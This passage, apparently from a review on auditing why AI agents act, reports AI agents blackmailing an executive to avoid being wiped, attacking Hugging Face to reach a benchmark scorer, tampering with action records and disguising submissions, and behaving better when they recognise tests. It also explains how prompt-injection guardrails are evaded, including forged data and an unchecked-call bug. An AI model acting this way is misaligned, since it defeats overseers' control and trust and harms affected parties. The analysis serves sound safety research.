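The score does contain some information about attacks. When Ahad and colleagues replaced Alice with Mallory, the margin was on average 0.53 lower than for the authorized call with Llama and 0.46 lower with Gemma. But the harmless change of source moved the score about twice as far as the loss of authorization did. At τ = 0, the harmless change turned "allow" into "flag" in 20 of the 24 cases with Llama and 18 with Gemma. A threshold set to avoid every false flag missed 75% of the unauthorized actions with Llama and 62.5% with Gemma.

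Such lookups also occur in ordinary tasks. Among 29 privileged actions in harmless benchmark runs, the user's request had the greater support in 75% of the relevant cases where the user had given the needed value, but in 17% of those where the agent had to look it up. This contradicts *CausalArmor*'s premise that the user's request dominates in harmless runs, at least for tasks that involve a lookup. The sample is too small to show how common the problem is in practice.

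A flag in *CausalArmor* only sends the text to be rewritten, and a good rewriter should leave the account number alone. Ahad and colleagues found that their version flagged 18 of 26 harmless decisions and took an average of 2.4 seconds per rewrite, but they don't claim that the tasks failed as a result. Flags on harmless decisions are a more serious problem for an auditor who treats the score itself as a finding, because the tool's reply may have more influence than the user even when a transfer is proper.

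The code for *CausalArmor* was not available, so Ahad and colleagues rebuilt its scoring from the published formula for this experiment. On AgentDojo, their version let through 3.4% of 949 attacks and completed 51.5% of ordinary tasks, whereas Kim and colleagues report averages of 0.29% and 75.1% over several agent models. The original's exact error rates may therefore differ, but the direction of the effect is probably the same, because it follows from deleting text that the call needs. Another limitation is that Ahad and colleagues wrote the unauthorized calls instead of using ones the agents chose.

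Asking a language model to judge the influential text doesn't fully solve the problem. When the outside text agreed with the user, a monitor called AgentWatcher flagged 4 of the 24 authorized actions and 21 of the 24 unauthorized ones. When the text conflicted with the user's request, the monitor flagged all 48 actions, authorized or not.

*AttriGuard* was designed with the difference between information and control in mind, but it also had trouble with these cases. In 240 trials of each kind, it blocked 47.1% of the authorized actions and 36.3% of the unauthorized ones. The confidence interval for the difference runs from blocking unauthorized actions 36.3 percentage points less often to blocking them 14.6 points more often. Since the interval includes zero, the result doesn't show that the guardrail blocks unauthorized actions less often than authorized ones, but it gives no sign that the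 guardrail blocks them more often either.

This happens because the rerun comes first, and calls it reproduces exactly go ahead without further review. The rerun exactly reproduced the unauthorized call in 57.5% of trials and the authorized call in only 29.2%. The language-model judge blocked 85% of the unauthorized calls that reached it and 66% of the authorized ones, but fewer unauthorized calls reached it. Unauthorized calls may have matched more often because a rewritten instruction such as "the text states that the money should go to Mallory" still tells the agent where to send the money. Ahad and colleagues say their data can't establish whether the conflicting text caused the matches.

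They did not test *AgentSentry*, which should do better on the harmless lookups because it removes only apparent instructions and would leave Alice's account number in place. But it would also leave a forged number in place. Both evasive attacks that got past it gave the attacker's address as ordinary data, with no instruction to remove. A genuine value and a forged one can affect the call in the same way, so rerunning the agent with them in place cannot distinguish them. The auditor has to know which sources the user allowed to supply the value, and check whether the value is correct.

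### What happened when the agents kept going

*AttriGuard* did much better when Ahad and colleagues let agents work on 14 benchmark tasks from start to finish. They ran each task five times with clean, agreeing and conflicting outside text, both with and without the guardrail, for 420 runs in total. With conflicting text, the unauthorized outcome occurred in 24.3% of runs without the guardrail and 2.9% with it, a difference of 21.4 percentage points (interval 4.3 to 42.9).

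The authorized outcome also rose from 54.3% to 67.1% of the runs with conflicting text, though this difference could be due to chance. The researchers had predicted that the guardrail would make users lose more of their authorized outcomes when the text conflicted with the request than when it agreed, but they found the opposite. After *AttriGuard* blocked an unauthorized call, the agent returned to the user's task and completed the authorized action in 12 of 13 cases. After *AttriGuard* blocked an authorized call, the user lost the intended outcome in all nine cases.

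The tested version of the guardrail also had a flaw. If the guardrail had blocked calls and the agent had received only empty results, the guardrail could skip its check of the next set of calls. As a result, 18 of 168 privileged calls in the defended runs went unchecked, and two of them led to the unauthorized outcome. A small change to the code restored the check. Even when a guardrail was on during an incident, then, an auditor still has to establish that it examined the call in question.

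## Whether the agent's stated reasoning caused its action

The guardrails trace a tool call to the user or to text from outside, but the agent's own reasoning text can also lead to a call. Suppose the refund agent reads the planted note, writes "the parcel arrived damaged, so the customer qualifies" and pays the refund. An auditor could claim that this sentence affected the action, meaning that the agent would have been less likely to pay without it. The auditor could separately claim that the sentence reports the action's real causes, a property researchers call faithfulness.

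Whether stated reasoning affects an action and whether it is faithful are separate questions. For example, a note may lead an agent to write a sentence that affects a payment but doesn't mention the note. If the agent instead writes "the note tells me to pay" but would have paid without writing it, the sentence is accurate but has no effect on the payment. Changing the text tests only whether it affects the action. To test faithfulness, the auditor also has to change the things the text mentions or leaves out, such as the note.

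### Regenerating the text from one sentence onward

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, measured how much individual sentences affect a decision. They studied four open-weight reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The scenario comes from Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment. An AI email assistant learns that the company will wipe it at 5 p.m. and that the executive in charge of the wipe is having an affair. For each model, the researchers collected 20 runs that ended in blackmail, then tested the reasoning one sentence at a time:

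1. Keep the reasoning before sentence Sᵢ and delete everything from Sᵢ onward.
2. Have the model continue from that point 100 times.
3. Select the continuations in which the new sentence in that position, Tᵢ, differs in meaning from Sᵢ. (A program scores the similarity of the two sentences, and a score below the median counts as different.)
4. Have another language model sort the final responses into six classes, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.
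5. Compare these outcomes with the outcomes when Sᵢ stays in place.

This is the resampling that Shah applies to whole steps, but on a finer scale. The importance of a sentence is

importance(Sᵢ) = D[p(outcome | Tᵢ differs from Sᵢ) ‖ p(outcome | Sᵢ kept)]

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p ln(p/q)

If the refund agent pays in 60% of continuations with the sentence about damage and in 20% without it, the divergence is 0.2 ln(0.2/0.6) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.4) = 0.33. If the rate falls only from 60% to 57%, the divergence is about 0.002. The divergence is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a sentence made blackmail more or less likely.

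### Ideas that come back

By this measure, all kinds of sentence were about equally important. One reason is that a model often restates a deleted idea later. Suppose the refund agent's sentence about damage is deleted, but two sentences later the agent writes that damaged goods call for a refund. The payment rate then hardly changes, so the idea looks unimportant even if the payment depends on it.

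Macar and colleagues therefore gave each idea a resilience score, the number of times they had to delete it before the model stopped restating it. After each deletion, the program searches the model's new continuation for the sentence closest in meaning to the original. If that sentence is similar enough, the program deletes the text from there onward and has the model continue again.

They then recalculated importance using only continuations in which the idea never returned:

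importance++(Sᵢ) = D[p(outcome | no Tⱼ resembles Sᵢ, for all j ≥ i) ‖ p(outcome | Sᵢ kept)]

This measure separated the kinds of sentence more clearly. Statements of self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", were the easiest to remove in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. If the only outcomes were blackmail and no blackmail, and blackmail occurred in 60% of runs, that would correspond to a change of about 2 to 4 percentage points in the blackmail rate. Sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing the executive to say that his affair will come out, were more important.

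The high scores for plans may be partly due to selection. The second measure keeps or discards continuations according to what the model wrote after the deletion. A continuation that never mentions threatening the executive can hardly end in a threat, so plans would score highly even if the written plan only recorded a decision the model had already made. This selection would normally raise the score for self-preservation too, which makes the low score there more convincing. In a separate test that also supports the low score, the researchers inserted statements of self-preservation into the reasoning, and the blackmail rate hardly changed.

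### What the blackmail study shows about motive

Macar and colleagues say that their result challenges the idea that self-preservation drives the blackmail, and that the models' statements about self-preservation look more like rationalizations after the fact. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that writing these statements makes little difference to what the models do next.

A disposition can affect behaviour without appearing in the model's written reasoning. The emails about the wipe stay in the prompt, so a model inclined to avoid shutdown can respond to them whether or not it writes that it wants to survive. Its plans can also imply that aim. In one of the paper's examples, the model plans to expose the affair unless the executive cancels the wipe, which makes sense only if the model is trying to prevent the wipe. Deleting "my primary goal is survival" doesn't stop the model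 from forming that plan.

The researchers acknowledge that their method uses only text, so it may miss differences between what a model writes and what happens inside it. They still consider the result informative because a model working through a complicated situation often has to write down its goals and conclusions to use them. This argument is stronger for plans with many parts than for a simple preference, which a model could act on without writing anything.

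To test the motive, an auditor would have to change the situation. One version of the emails could say that the company will keep the assistant running whatever it does, but still reveal the affair. Another could say that blackmail would not stop the wipe. Much less blackmail in both versions would be evidence that the models act to avoid shutdown, even if no sentence about survival in their stated reasoning affects what they do. The labelling experiment by Lynch and colleagues has this design.

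### Why written edits had less effect

Many earlier studies tested reasoning by inserting sentences that the researchers had written themselves. Macar and colleagues compared this with sentences the model produced at the same point in its own reasoning. They used the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing, and inserted sentences that might discourage the model, for example by expressing doubt, raising an ethical concern or suggesting an alternative. The sentences came from four sources:

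- the researchers
- other models' reasoning
- the same model's reasoning in other runs
- fresh continuations by the same model from the exact point of insertion, filtered for the intended meaning

Sentences from the first three sources barely changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing. Sentences from the last source had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. The pattern was similar whether the researchers chose the five most important positions in each run or random ones.

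A sentence therefore had to fit the point where it appeared as well as come from the same model. In one example, the model had just noted that starting the wipe required the executive's passcode. The researchers inserted "Actually, I'm not sure about this", but the model ignored it and went on discussing his keycard. In the blackmail scenario, the models ignored 25% to 28% of the sentences from the first three sources but only 11% of those they had produced at that point.

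But the immediate effects don't fully explain the difference in final outcomes. The model changed its plan straight after 67% of its own freshly produced sentences and after 62% to 65% of the others. The larger difference must have developed later, perhaps because the model returned to its original plan more often after a sentence that didn't fit. Macar and colleagues mention this kind of error correction as one reason artificial edits can understate the influence of reasoning.

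The same sentence in the same context has the same effect on a language model's continuation, whether a researcher or the model wrote it. The advantage of resampling must therefore come from the content of the sentences it yields. These sentences may fit the context better, but they may also express more than the experimenter intended. For example, "But is that ethical?" and "I should not threaten him" could both pass a filter for ethical concern, but the second would probably have a larger effect. Comparing resampled sentences with handwritten ones does not distinguish between these explanations.

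Resampling also can't supply a thought that the model never generates at the point being tested. If the refund agent never expresses doubt about a claim after reading the planted note, its continuations will contain no doubt to test. The auditor then has to write one, and if the written doubt has little effect, that is only weak evidence that the agent's reasoning doesn't matter.

### Contradicting the first step

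Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, used written edits and drew a much more sweeping conclusion. The framework treats an agent's reasoning steps and final answer as a structural causal model, in which each step depends on the question and on the steps before it. The test is an intervention, do(sₖ = s′ₖ), where a second language model writes s′ₖ to contradict the original step. The agent then produces the later steps and the answer again. A judge model scores the similarity S of the old and new answers from 0 to 1, and the faithfulness score is

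φ = 1 − S

If the answer stays nearly the same after a strong enough contradiction, the framework counts a violation.

In the experiment, an agent based on GPT-4o answered questions after the second model had reversed the logic of its first reasoning step.

| Type of question | Average φ | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.062 | 92% |
| Science | 0.030 | 96% |
| Mathematics | 0.329 | 20% |

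In one case, the first step was changed to a denial that humans cause global warming, but the agent gave almost the same answer as before (S = 0.97). Khanzadeh concludes that in such cases the stated reasoning does not produce the answer, which comes from information already stored in the model.

The agent may still have used its reasoning throughout the science questions, since Khanzadeh also reports that it often noticed the contradiction in a later step and corrected it. Because the agent rewrites every later step, the experiment measures only the total effect of the first one, which later corrections can reduce to zero. Macar and colleagues repeatedly remove an idea to try to address this problem. The contradictions were also written edits, and such edits had little effect in the blackmail scenario even where the model's own sentences had a large one.

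The difference between subjects is plausible because a model that already knows what causes global warming doesn't need to work it out, whereas a calculation often depends on intermediate results. However, Khanzadeh reports no placebo reruns from the original first step, so some of the 0.329 in mathematics may be random variation.

The number of cases behind the figures is also unclear. The experiment's description mentions 500 questions, but the discussion of the results refers to 30 reasoning traces and an overall violation rate of 76.7%. The percentages in the table can't all come from 30 traces, because rates of 92%, 96% and 20% would require at least 40 traces.

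### Moving the reasoning to another prompt

An agent's reasoning can affect its answer while leaving out what shaped the reasoning. To study this, Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice exam questions, asking each one 100 times with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)," and 100 times without it. They chose 40 questions on which the hint made the model give the hinted answer at least 10 percentage points more often. For each of these, they picked one chain of reasoning that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

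They then added this reasoning to a prompt without the hint, first only the first sentence, then the first two, and so on, and had the model continue 100 times from each point. The more of the reasoning they included, the more often the model chose the hinted answer. In most cases the increase was gradual, and no single sentence was responsible for it.

This is a form of mediation analysis, with the reasoning text as the mediator between the hint and the answer. The part of the effect that runs through the text is

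P(hinted answer | no hint, reasoning written with the hint) − P(hinted answer | no hint, reasoning written without it)

Suppose the model chooses the hinted answer 20% of the time without the hint and 70% with it. If it does so 60% of the time when its hinted reasoning appears in a prompt without the hint, then 40 of the 50 points run through the text, and the other 10 come from the hint's direct effect on the answer. (Activation patching applies the same idea to a model's internal states.)

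The transplants show that a hint can influence the answer through text that never mentions it. They don't show how much of the hint's average effect occurs through the text, because the researchers selected chains of reasoning that had reached the hinted answer. Reasoning that reached the same wrong answer without any hint might have a similar effect when transplanted. A control with such reasoning would show whether the hint leaves anything distinctive in the text.

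Macar and colleagues describe the process as "nudged reasoning", in which the hint biases many small choices, such as which facts the model recalls and whether it reconsiders. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind in these models, appeared 30% less often with a hint. An auditor looking for one false sentence might therefore find none, even though the reasoning as a whole is biased towards the hinted answer.

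The same paper looks for a similar influence in hiring. A small model, Qwen3-8B, decided whether to interview candidates whose résumés differed only in the name and email address, which suggested gender and ethnicity. Models almost never mention these characteristics in their reasoning. For résumés where the decision varied, the researchers grouped similar sentences from the reasoning and measured how the chance of a "yes" changed after each kind. Describing the candidate as overqualified, for instance, made a "no" much more likely. Sentences that appeared more often for one group of candidates tended to push the decision in the direction of the known bias, though the correlation was weak (r = 0.25).

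A regression attributed an average of 77.5% of the difference between Black women and White men to the sentences in the reasoning. This figure is less reliable than the resampling results because it is based on which sentences occurred with which decisions. The researchers note that "Therefore, the answer is no" precedes a "no" 99% of the time but has almost no effect, because the earlier reasoning has already determined the answer. A regression can attribute the decision to such a sentence even though the sentence only reports it.

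### Attributing a motive to OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, while they were supposed to be working on a cybersecurity benchmark. According to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI first said that the agents did this to steal the benchmark's solutions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two of whom work for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety group, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by wanting to understand the program that would score their work.

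They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. These transcripts are some of the most recent evidence about reasoning text in frontier models, and they show that it can still be very revealing. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this and continued because its task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. At least 20% wrote about wanting to tamper with the record of their actions. They showed no interest in disguising their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it too.

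The reasoning may still leave things out. Agents used harmless-sounding descriptions for some malicious submissions to Hugging Face, which suggests an effort to avoid notice, but in their reasoning they very rarely wrote about hiding anything from people. Perhaps they seldom had that aim, or they acted on it without writing it down. Some passages were so compressed that the investigators could not tell what they meant. Nobody measured how often the reasoning omitted something that affected the agents' behaviour.

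To study motive, the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
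| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Limited to one main motive per agent, Sol assigned "understanding or reaching the scorer" to about 60% of agents and "finding solutions or records" to about 30%. Wijk and colleagues warn that the two were often hard to separate, because an agent might look for records to learn about the scorer.

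The circumstances support their conclusion independently of the labels. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, and had already found an unintended way to produce the right answers, so a stolen answer would have added little. They held back because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained the answer. An agent in that position has much more reason to look for information about the scorer than for solutions. One leading agent also seemed to lose interest in the attack when it found no connection to the systems it wanted to manipulate. However, its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may just have stopped running.

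The labels are weaker evidence. The investigators had no time to check them carefully, and they found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Some of the agents in the attack were running on Sol too. All 100 agents joined the attack, so the table doesn't show whether interest in the scorer distinguished them from agents that stayed out. If nearly every agent on the benchmark wrote about the scorer, the count of 97 is little evidence of why these ones took part.

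The main text of the report describes no causal test of the motive. A simple test would be to tell some agents, truthfully, that the scorer checks only the answer, and see whether fewer of them join an attack in a simulated version of the same environment. Another would be to compare agents given solvable tasks with agents given impossible ones. Resampling could show whether the sentences about the scorer affected the decision to join. But the investigators couldn't query the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and closed it to research, including by its own staff.

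## Attributing an action to internal states

If nothing an agent wrote explains its action, the cause may be an internal state of the model. For example, an auditor might suspect that the agent refused an improper refund because it recognized that it was being tested. Without access to the model's activations, the auditor can rule out some such explanations but can't establish which internal state caused the action.

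### What behaviour can identify

Two programs can check in different ways whether a list of three numbers contains 1, 2 and 3 exactly once each. Users can enter only 1, 2 or 3 in each position. The first program sorts the list and compares the result with 1, 2, 3. The second returns "yes" if it finds no duplicates, which is enough because three different numbers chosen from 1, 2 and 3 must be all of them. The programs agree on all 27 permitted lists, so no experiment on those inputs can show which one is running, even though only the first produces a sorted list internally. If users could also enter 4, the list 1, 2, 4 would separate them, because the first would return "no" and the second "yes".

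The task comes from *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), in which Sun and Toneva built networks that solve a ten-number version by sorting or by counting. The task shows that behaviour identifies at most a class of mechanisms, those that give the same response to every permitted input (or the same response probabilities, if the agent chooses at random). In practice the class is wider, because nobody can try every input. For example, a program that always returned "no" would agree with both the sorting and counting programs on 99.96% of randomly chosen ten-number lists.

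Behaviour can still support some claims about internal states. When researchers pushed a grid-world agent to the opposite wall and it still found the reward, they could conclude that it stored the information it needed internally, though not where or in what form. If a planted note changes what a language model does next, something inside the model must carry the note's influence. But to claim that the model refused because it recognized a test, the auditor would need to exclude every other mechanism that produces the same refusals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out that models with identical behaviour can rely on very different computations, some robust and others brittle.

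### Activation patching

With access to activations, an auditor can intervene between the input and the output. A language model processes text in successive layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers for every token. Activation patching copies some of these numbers from one run into another. In the refund case, it would work as follows:

1. Prepare two versions of the order record, one with the planted note and one with a harmless note of the same length.
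2. Run the model on both and save the activations.
3. Run it again on the harmless version, but at one layer and one token, overwrite the activations with those saved from the planted version. Let the model compute everything after that point normally.
4. Measure the probability of the refund call.
5. Repeat for other layers and tokens.

Suppose the refund probability is 0.60 with the planted note, 0.20 with the harmless one and 0.50 after a patch. The patched activations then mediate (0.50 − 0.20) / (0.60 − 0.20) = 75% of the note's effect.

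The auditor can also patch in the opposite direction, copying activations from the harmless version into the run with the planted note. The two directions may give different results. If two parts of the model each carry enough of the note's influence to produce a refund, copying either part's activations into the harmless run will produce the refund, but replacing only one part's activations in the run with the note will not prevent it. Overwriting a whole layer at every token transfers the entire effect by construction, so only patching a small part of the model helps to locate the effect.

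### Matching a network to an algorithm

Patching can show which parts of the network carry an influence, but not what their activations represent. Causal abstraction addresses this by comparing the network with a simpler algorithm. The auditor matches each variable in the algorithm to a group of neurons, then checks whether changing the variable has the same effect as changing the neurons. If it always does, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

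The usual test uses two inputs, a base and a source. The auditor runs the algorithm on the base but sets one variable to the value it has on the source, then does the same with the corresponding neurons in the network. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base–source pairs for which the algorithm and the network then give the same output.

A small network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs A and B is 1, can serve as an example. It has two hidden neurons:

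- h₁ = 1 if A + B is at least 1, and 0 otherwise
- h₂ = 1 if A + B is 2, and 0 otherwise

The output is 1 if h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0. Now compare two algorithms that also compute XOR:

- **Either but not both.** P = (A or B) and Q = (A and B), and the output is 1 if P is true and Q is false. Match P to h₁.
- **Compare.** X = A, and the output is 1 if X differs from B. Match X to h₁.

The four possible inputs give 16 base–source pairs. "Either but not both" agrees with the network on all 16, so P has an IIA of 1. "Compare" agrees on only 9, an IIA of 0.56. For example, with base (0, 0) and source (0, 1), X stays at 0 and the algorithm outputs 0, but h₁ changes to 1 and the network outputs 1. Matching X to other neurons wouldn't give a perfect score either, because both neurons depend only on A + B and so have the same values for (1, 0) and (0, 1). The intervention shows that only one of the two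 algorithms describes this network, even though they behave identically.

### How many explanations fit

In larger networks, several conflicting explanations can pass such tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to search exhaustively for many kinds of explanation. Their main example computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They searched in two ways. One starts with a circuit (a subset of the neurons and connections) and interprets what each of its neurons does. The other starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that match its variables.

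| What they searched for | Test | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits that reproduce the behaviour | Correct outputs with the rest of the network removed | 85 |
| Interpretations of a circuit | Logic gates consistent with the neurons' activations | 536 per circuit on average |
| Algorithms that align with the network | IIA of 1 | Both of the two they tried |
| Places where those algorithms align | IIA of 1 | 159 for the two together |

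That makes about 45,700 explanations of one tiny network, and Méloux and colleagues consider most of them incompatible. In another XOR network of the same size, they found 59 circuits with 114,230 interpretations. They also tested all 56 XOR formulas up to a certain complexity, and four aligned perfectly, each in two to four places.

There are many interpretations partly because a neuron can have more than two levels of activation. One neuron in the second network has high activation when both inputs are 0, intermediate activation when only one is 0, and low activation when both are 1. The neuron seems to compute whether at least one input is 0 if the researcher sets the threshold for counting it as active below the intermediate level, or whether both are 0 if the threshold is above that level.

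Some of the conflict is less serious than it appears from the counts. The four formulas that aligned with the second network all use the same two facts, whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are. They differ only in negations and redundant steps, so an auditor would be unlikely to see them as competing explanations of the network's answer.

When the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit approach and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm approach. These medians exclude networks for which the researchers found no explanation. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal match to an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four functions.

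Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't search all of it, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' output. Nobody can run an exhaustive search on a language model, so we don't know how severe the problem is there. The researchers argue that anyone who expects it to disappear at larger scale has to show why.

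### Whether an explanation has to be unique

One response is to apply stricter criteria, but preferring the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues suggest implementing causal abstraction more fully, so that an explanation has to account for all of the network's states and justify whatever it leaves out.

Another approach is to combine several tests, which helped with the second XOR network. For one of its circuits, consistency with the activations left open whether a certain neuron encodes that both inputs are 1 or that at least one is. Intervention settled this, because in every perfect match between the network and a formula, the neuron encodes that both inputs are 1. It didn't settle which of two other neurons encodes that at least one input is 1.

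Some researchers accept explanations that aren't unique, as long as they correctly predict the effects of interventions. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute in which critics said that one method could activate "dormant pathways" that play no part in the network's ordinary computation. The method's defenders replied, in part, that people could still use the resulting explanations to predict and control the network. That may satisfy a developer who wants to prevent a behaviour. An auditor who has to say why an agent acted needs the pathway that was actually in use, but doesn't necessarily need a unique explanation of the whole network. If all the surviving explanations agree on the point in question, the auditor can report that point and leave the rest open. Similarly, the bounds on the probability of necessity sometimes support a conclusion without giving a single value.

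It may also be possible to recognize explanations that differ only superficially. Sun and Toneva treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To estimate whether two networks share an explanation, they make altered copies of each by changing parts outside its circuit. They then check whether a network's activations are closer to those of its own copy or of the other network. Their measure, congruity, is 1 if each is closer equally often and 0 if the network's own copy is always closer.

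They tested this on 600 networks that used six known methods for the number-list task and were at least 96% accurate. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the four sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting. It also separated two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on a task where earlier researchers had found that the families use different circuits. It averaged 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

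A provider might use such a measure to check whether an updated model still works the same way as the one involved in an incident. But the method requires access to the model's activations, so a black-box auditor can't apply it. It also depends on knowing which parts of the model lie outside the circuit, which is difficult if many different circuits reproduce the behaviour.

### Suppressing the recognition of a test

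Developers have begun to change internal representations while a model works on agentic tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from 2025, describes an attempt to find out whether the model behaved well partly because it recognized tests. The researchers identified directions in the model's activations that seemed to represent being in a test. Some came from contrasting two descriptions, one of an AI talking with a user and one of an AI undergoing a simulated test. Others came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many separate features. To suppress a direction v, they subtracted a multiple of it from the activations h while the model was running:

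h′ = h − αv

The constant α sets the strength. They then measured how often the model mentioned a test and how often it took harmful actions.

| Scenarios | Mentioned a test, unchanged model | Harmful actions, unchanged model | Harmful actions with a direction suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temptations to misbehave (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
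| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

As a control, the researchers suppressed ten randomly chosen features at the same strength in the first set of scenarios. Mentions of a test fell less, and the model took no harmful actions. This is good evidence that the harmful actions weren't caused just by disturbing the model. The effect was also limited. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, took harmful actions in about 11% of the same 100 scenarios without any suppression, and in over 40% of the sabotage scenarios.

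A direction in this experiment could combine recognition of a test with a tendency to behave ethically, in which case suppressing it would weaken both. Anthropic considers this less likely because the descriptions and features don't refer to good or bad conduct. Suppression could also have mildly damaged the model's reasoning, even though the researchers excluded garbled transcripts and chose the strength to produce the largest visible effects without seriously degrading the output. In one run with a direction suppressed, the model deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should, and Anthropic says this may be because its reasoning had deteriorated.

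Emotion concepts can influence harmful behaviour too. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling 171 different emotions, then averaged its activations on the stories to find a direction for each emotion. They report that changing the activations along these directions affects how often the model blackmails someone or cheats on a task. According to The Decoder, amplifying "desperate" led to more cheating, and in some runs the written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. Deleting or editing sentences in that reasoning would be unlikely to reveal the influence, because no sentence expresses it.

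The effects of changing a representation can be hard to predict. *Section 4b*, an unofficial summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a feature for unsafe code that was active when the model searched for login credentials it wasn't supposed to use. Strongly amplifying the feature reduced the rate at which the model persisted with the search from about 90% to nearly zero, and the model refused instead. The summary's explanation is that the feature represents both the unsafe action and the fact that it is bad.

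### Why a changed rate doesn't explain a past action

Suppose an agent pays improper refunds in 5% of ordinary runs, and amplifying a representation of urgency raises the rate to 20%. If the agent pays an improper refund during amplification, the probability that the amplification was necessary is at least (0.20 − 0.05) / 0.20 = 75%. But the incident under investigation happened without amplification. Planted notes could have caused all of the improper refunds in ordinary runs, with the representation of urgency playing no part.

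Suppressing a representation comes closer to answering the auditor's question, because it removes something that may have contributed to the action. However, subtracting a fixed amount changes the activations even if the representation was inactive, and may push them to a level that never occurs in ordinary use. If the agent then acts differently, the auditor learns that this artificial state can change the action, but not that the representation caused the original one.

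The file-deletion example comes closer to explaining a single action. Given the same prompt without suppression, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to delete the files, and it didn't mention a test. Anthropic takes this as suggestive evidence that unspoken recognition of a test contributed to the refusal. To make the case stronger, researchers could:

- check that the direction was active in the original run before the refusal
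- replace its value with one from a closely matched prompt that the model treats as real, instead of subtracting a fixed amount
- suppress random directions on the same prompt
- repeat each version several times

Anthropic also looked for a link between the features and behaviour in unaltered runs. The researchers collected ten responses to each of the 100 prompts from an earlier version of the model. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features' activity predicted bad behaviour slightly better than chance. The researchers conclude that the features explain only a small part of the variation, so even a reliable effect of suppressing them would explain little about most individual actions.

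An internal state that is active during an action didn't necessarily cause it. In 2026, Anthropic reported that its interpretability analyses indicate that Claude Mythos 5 is aware that some of its destructive actions are transgressive while it carries them out. This awareness could matter when judging the model's conduct, but the model might have acted the same way without it.

An auditor who has the model's weights can do much of this work after an incident, even if nobody saved the activations. Running the recorded context through the same weights will reproduce the activations, apart from small rounding differences. That requires the complete context and the exact model version.

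## What past behaviour cannot settle about behaviour elsewhere

An auditor studies an incident that has already happened, but someone who wants to use the same agent elsewhere has to predict what it will do in a new situation. Suppose a second shop, which has no fraud check, is thinking of using the refund agent. The first shop's auditor may have shown that fraud warnings cause the agent to ask a manager for approval. That explains the agent's past requests, but not how it will treat suspicious claims when no warning can ever appear.

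If the second shop can build a realistic copy of its own system, it can run the agent there and measure how the agent behaves. But some situations are too dangerous or expensive to set up, some don't exist yet, and an agent that recognizes a test may act differently in it. The shop then has to predict the agent's behaviour from what it did in other situations, together with assumptions about what carries over.

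### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved a general limit on such predictions, the causal hierarchy theorem. Informally, knowing every answer at one level of causal question (association, intervention or counterfactual) almost never determines every answer at the next. According to *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023), for any model that answers questions about association, there is a second model that gives the same answers to those questions but different answers about interventions. The hidden plan behind the credentials file and the two samplers that pay equally often are examples, one for each step between levels.

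"Almost never" here means that the models in which a lower level determines a higher one have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from a continuous distribution has probability zero of being one of them, according to *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024). *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) adds that the step from association to intervention has no exceptions unless the auditor makes assumptions. The step from intervention to counterfactuals does have exceptions. For example, if harm follows in every run with a planted note and in no run without it, the note was necessary for the harm in every case, whichever sampler the provider uses.

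The missing information can also be large. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) studies a family of simple models with yes-or-no variables. In these models, even someone who knows all the observational probabilities needs extra information to specify the effects of interventions, and the amount grows with the square of the number of variables.

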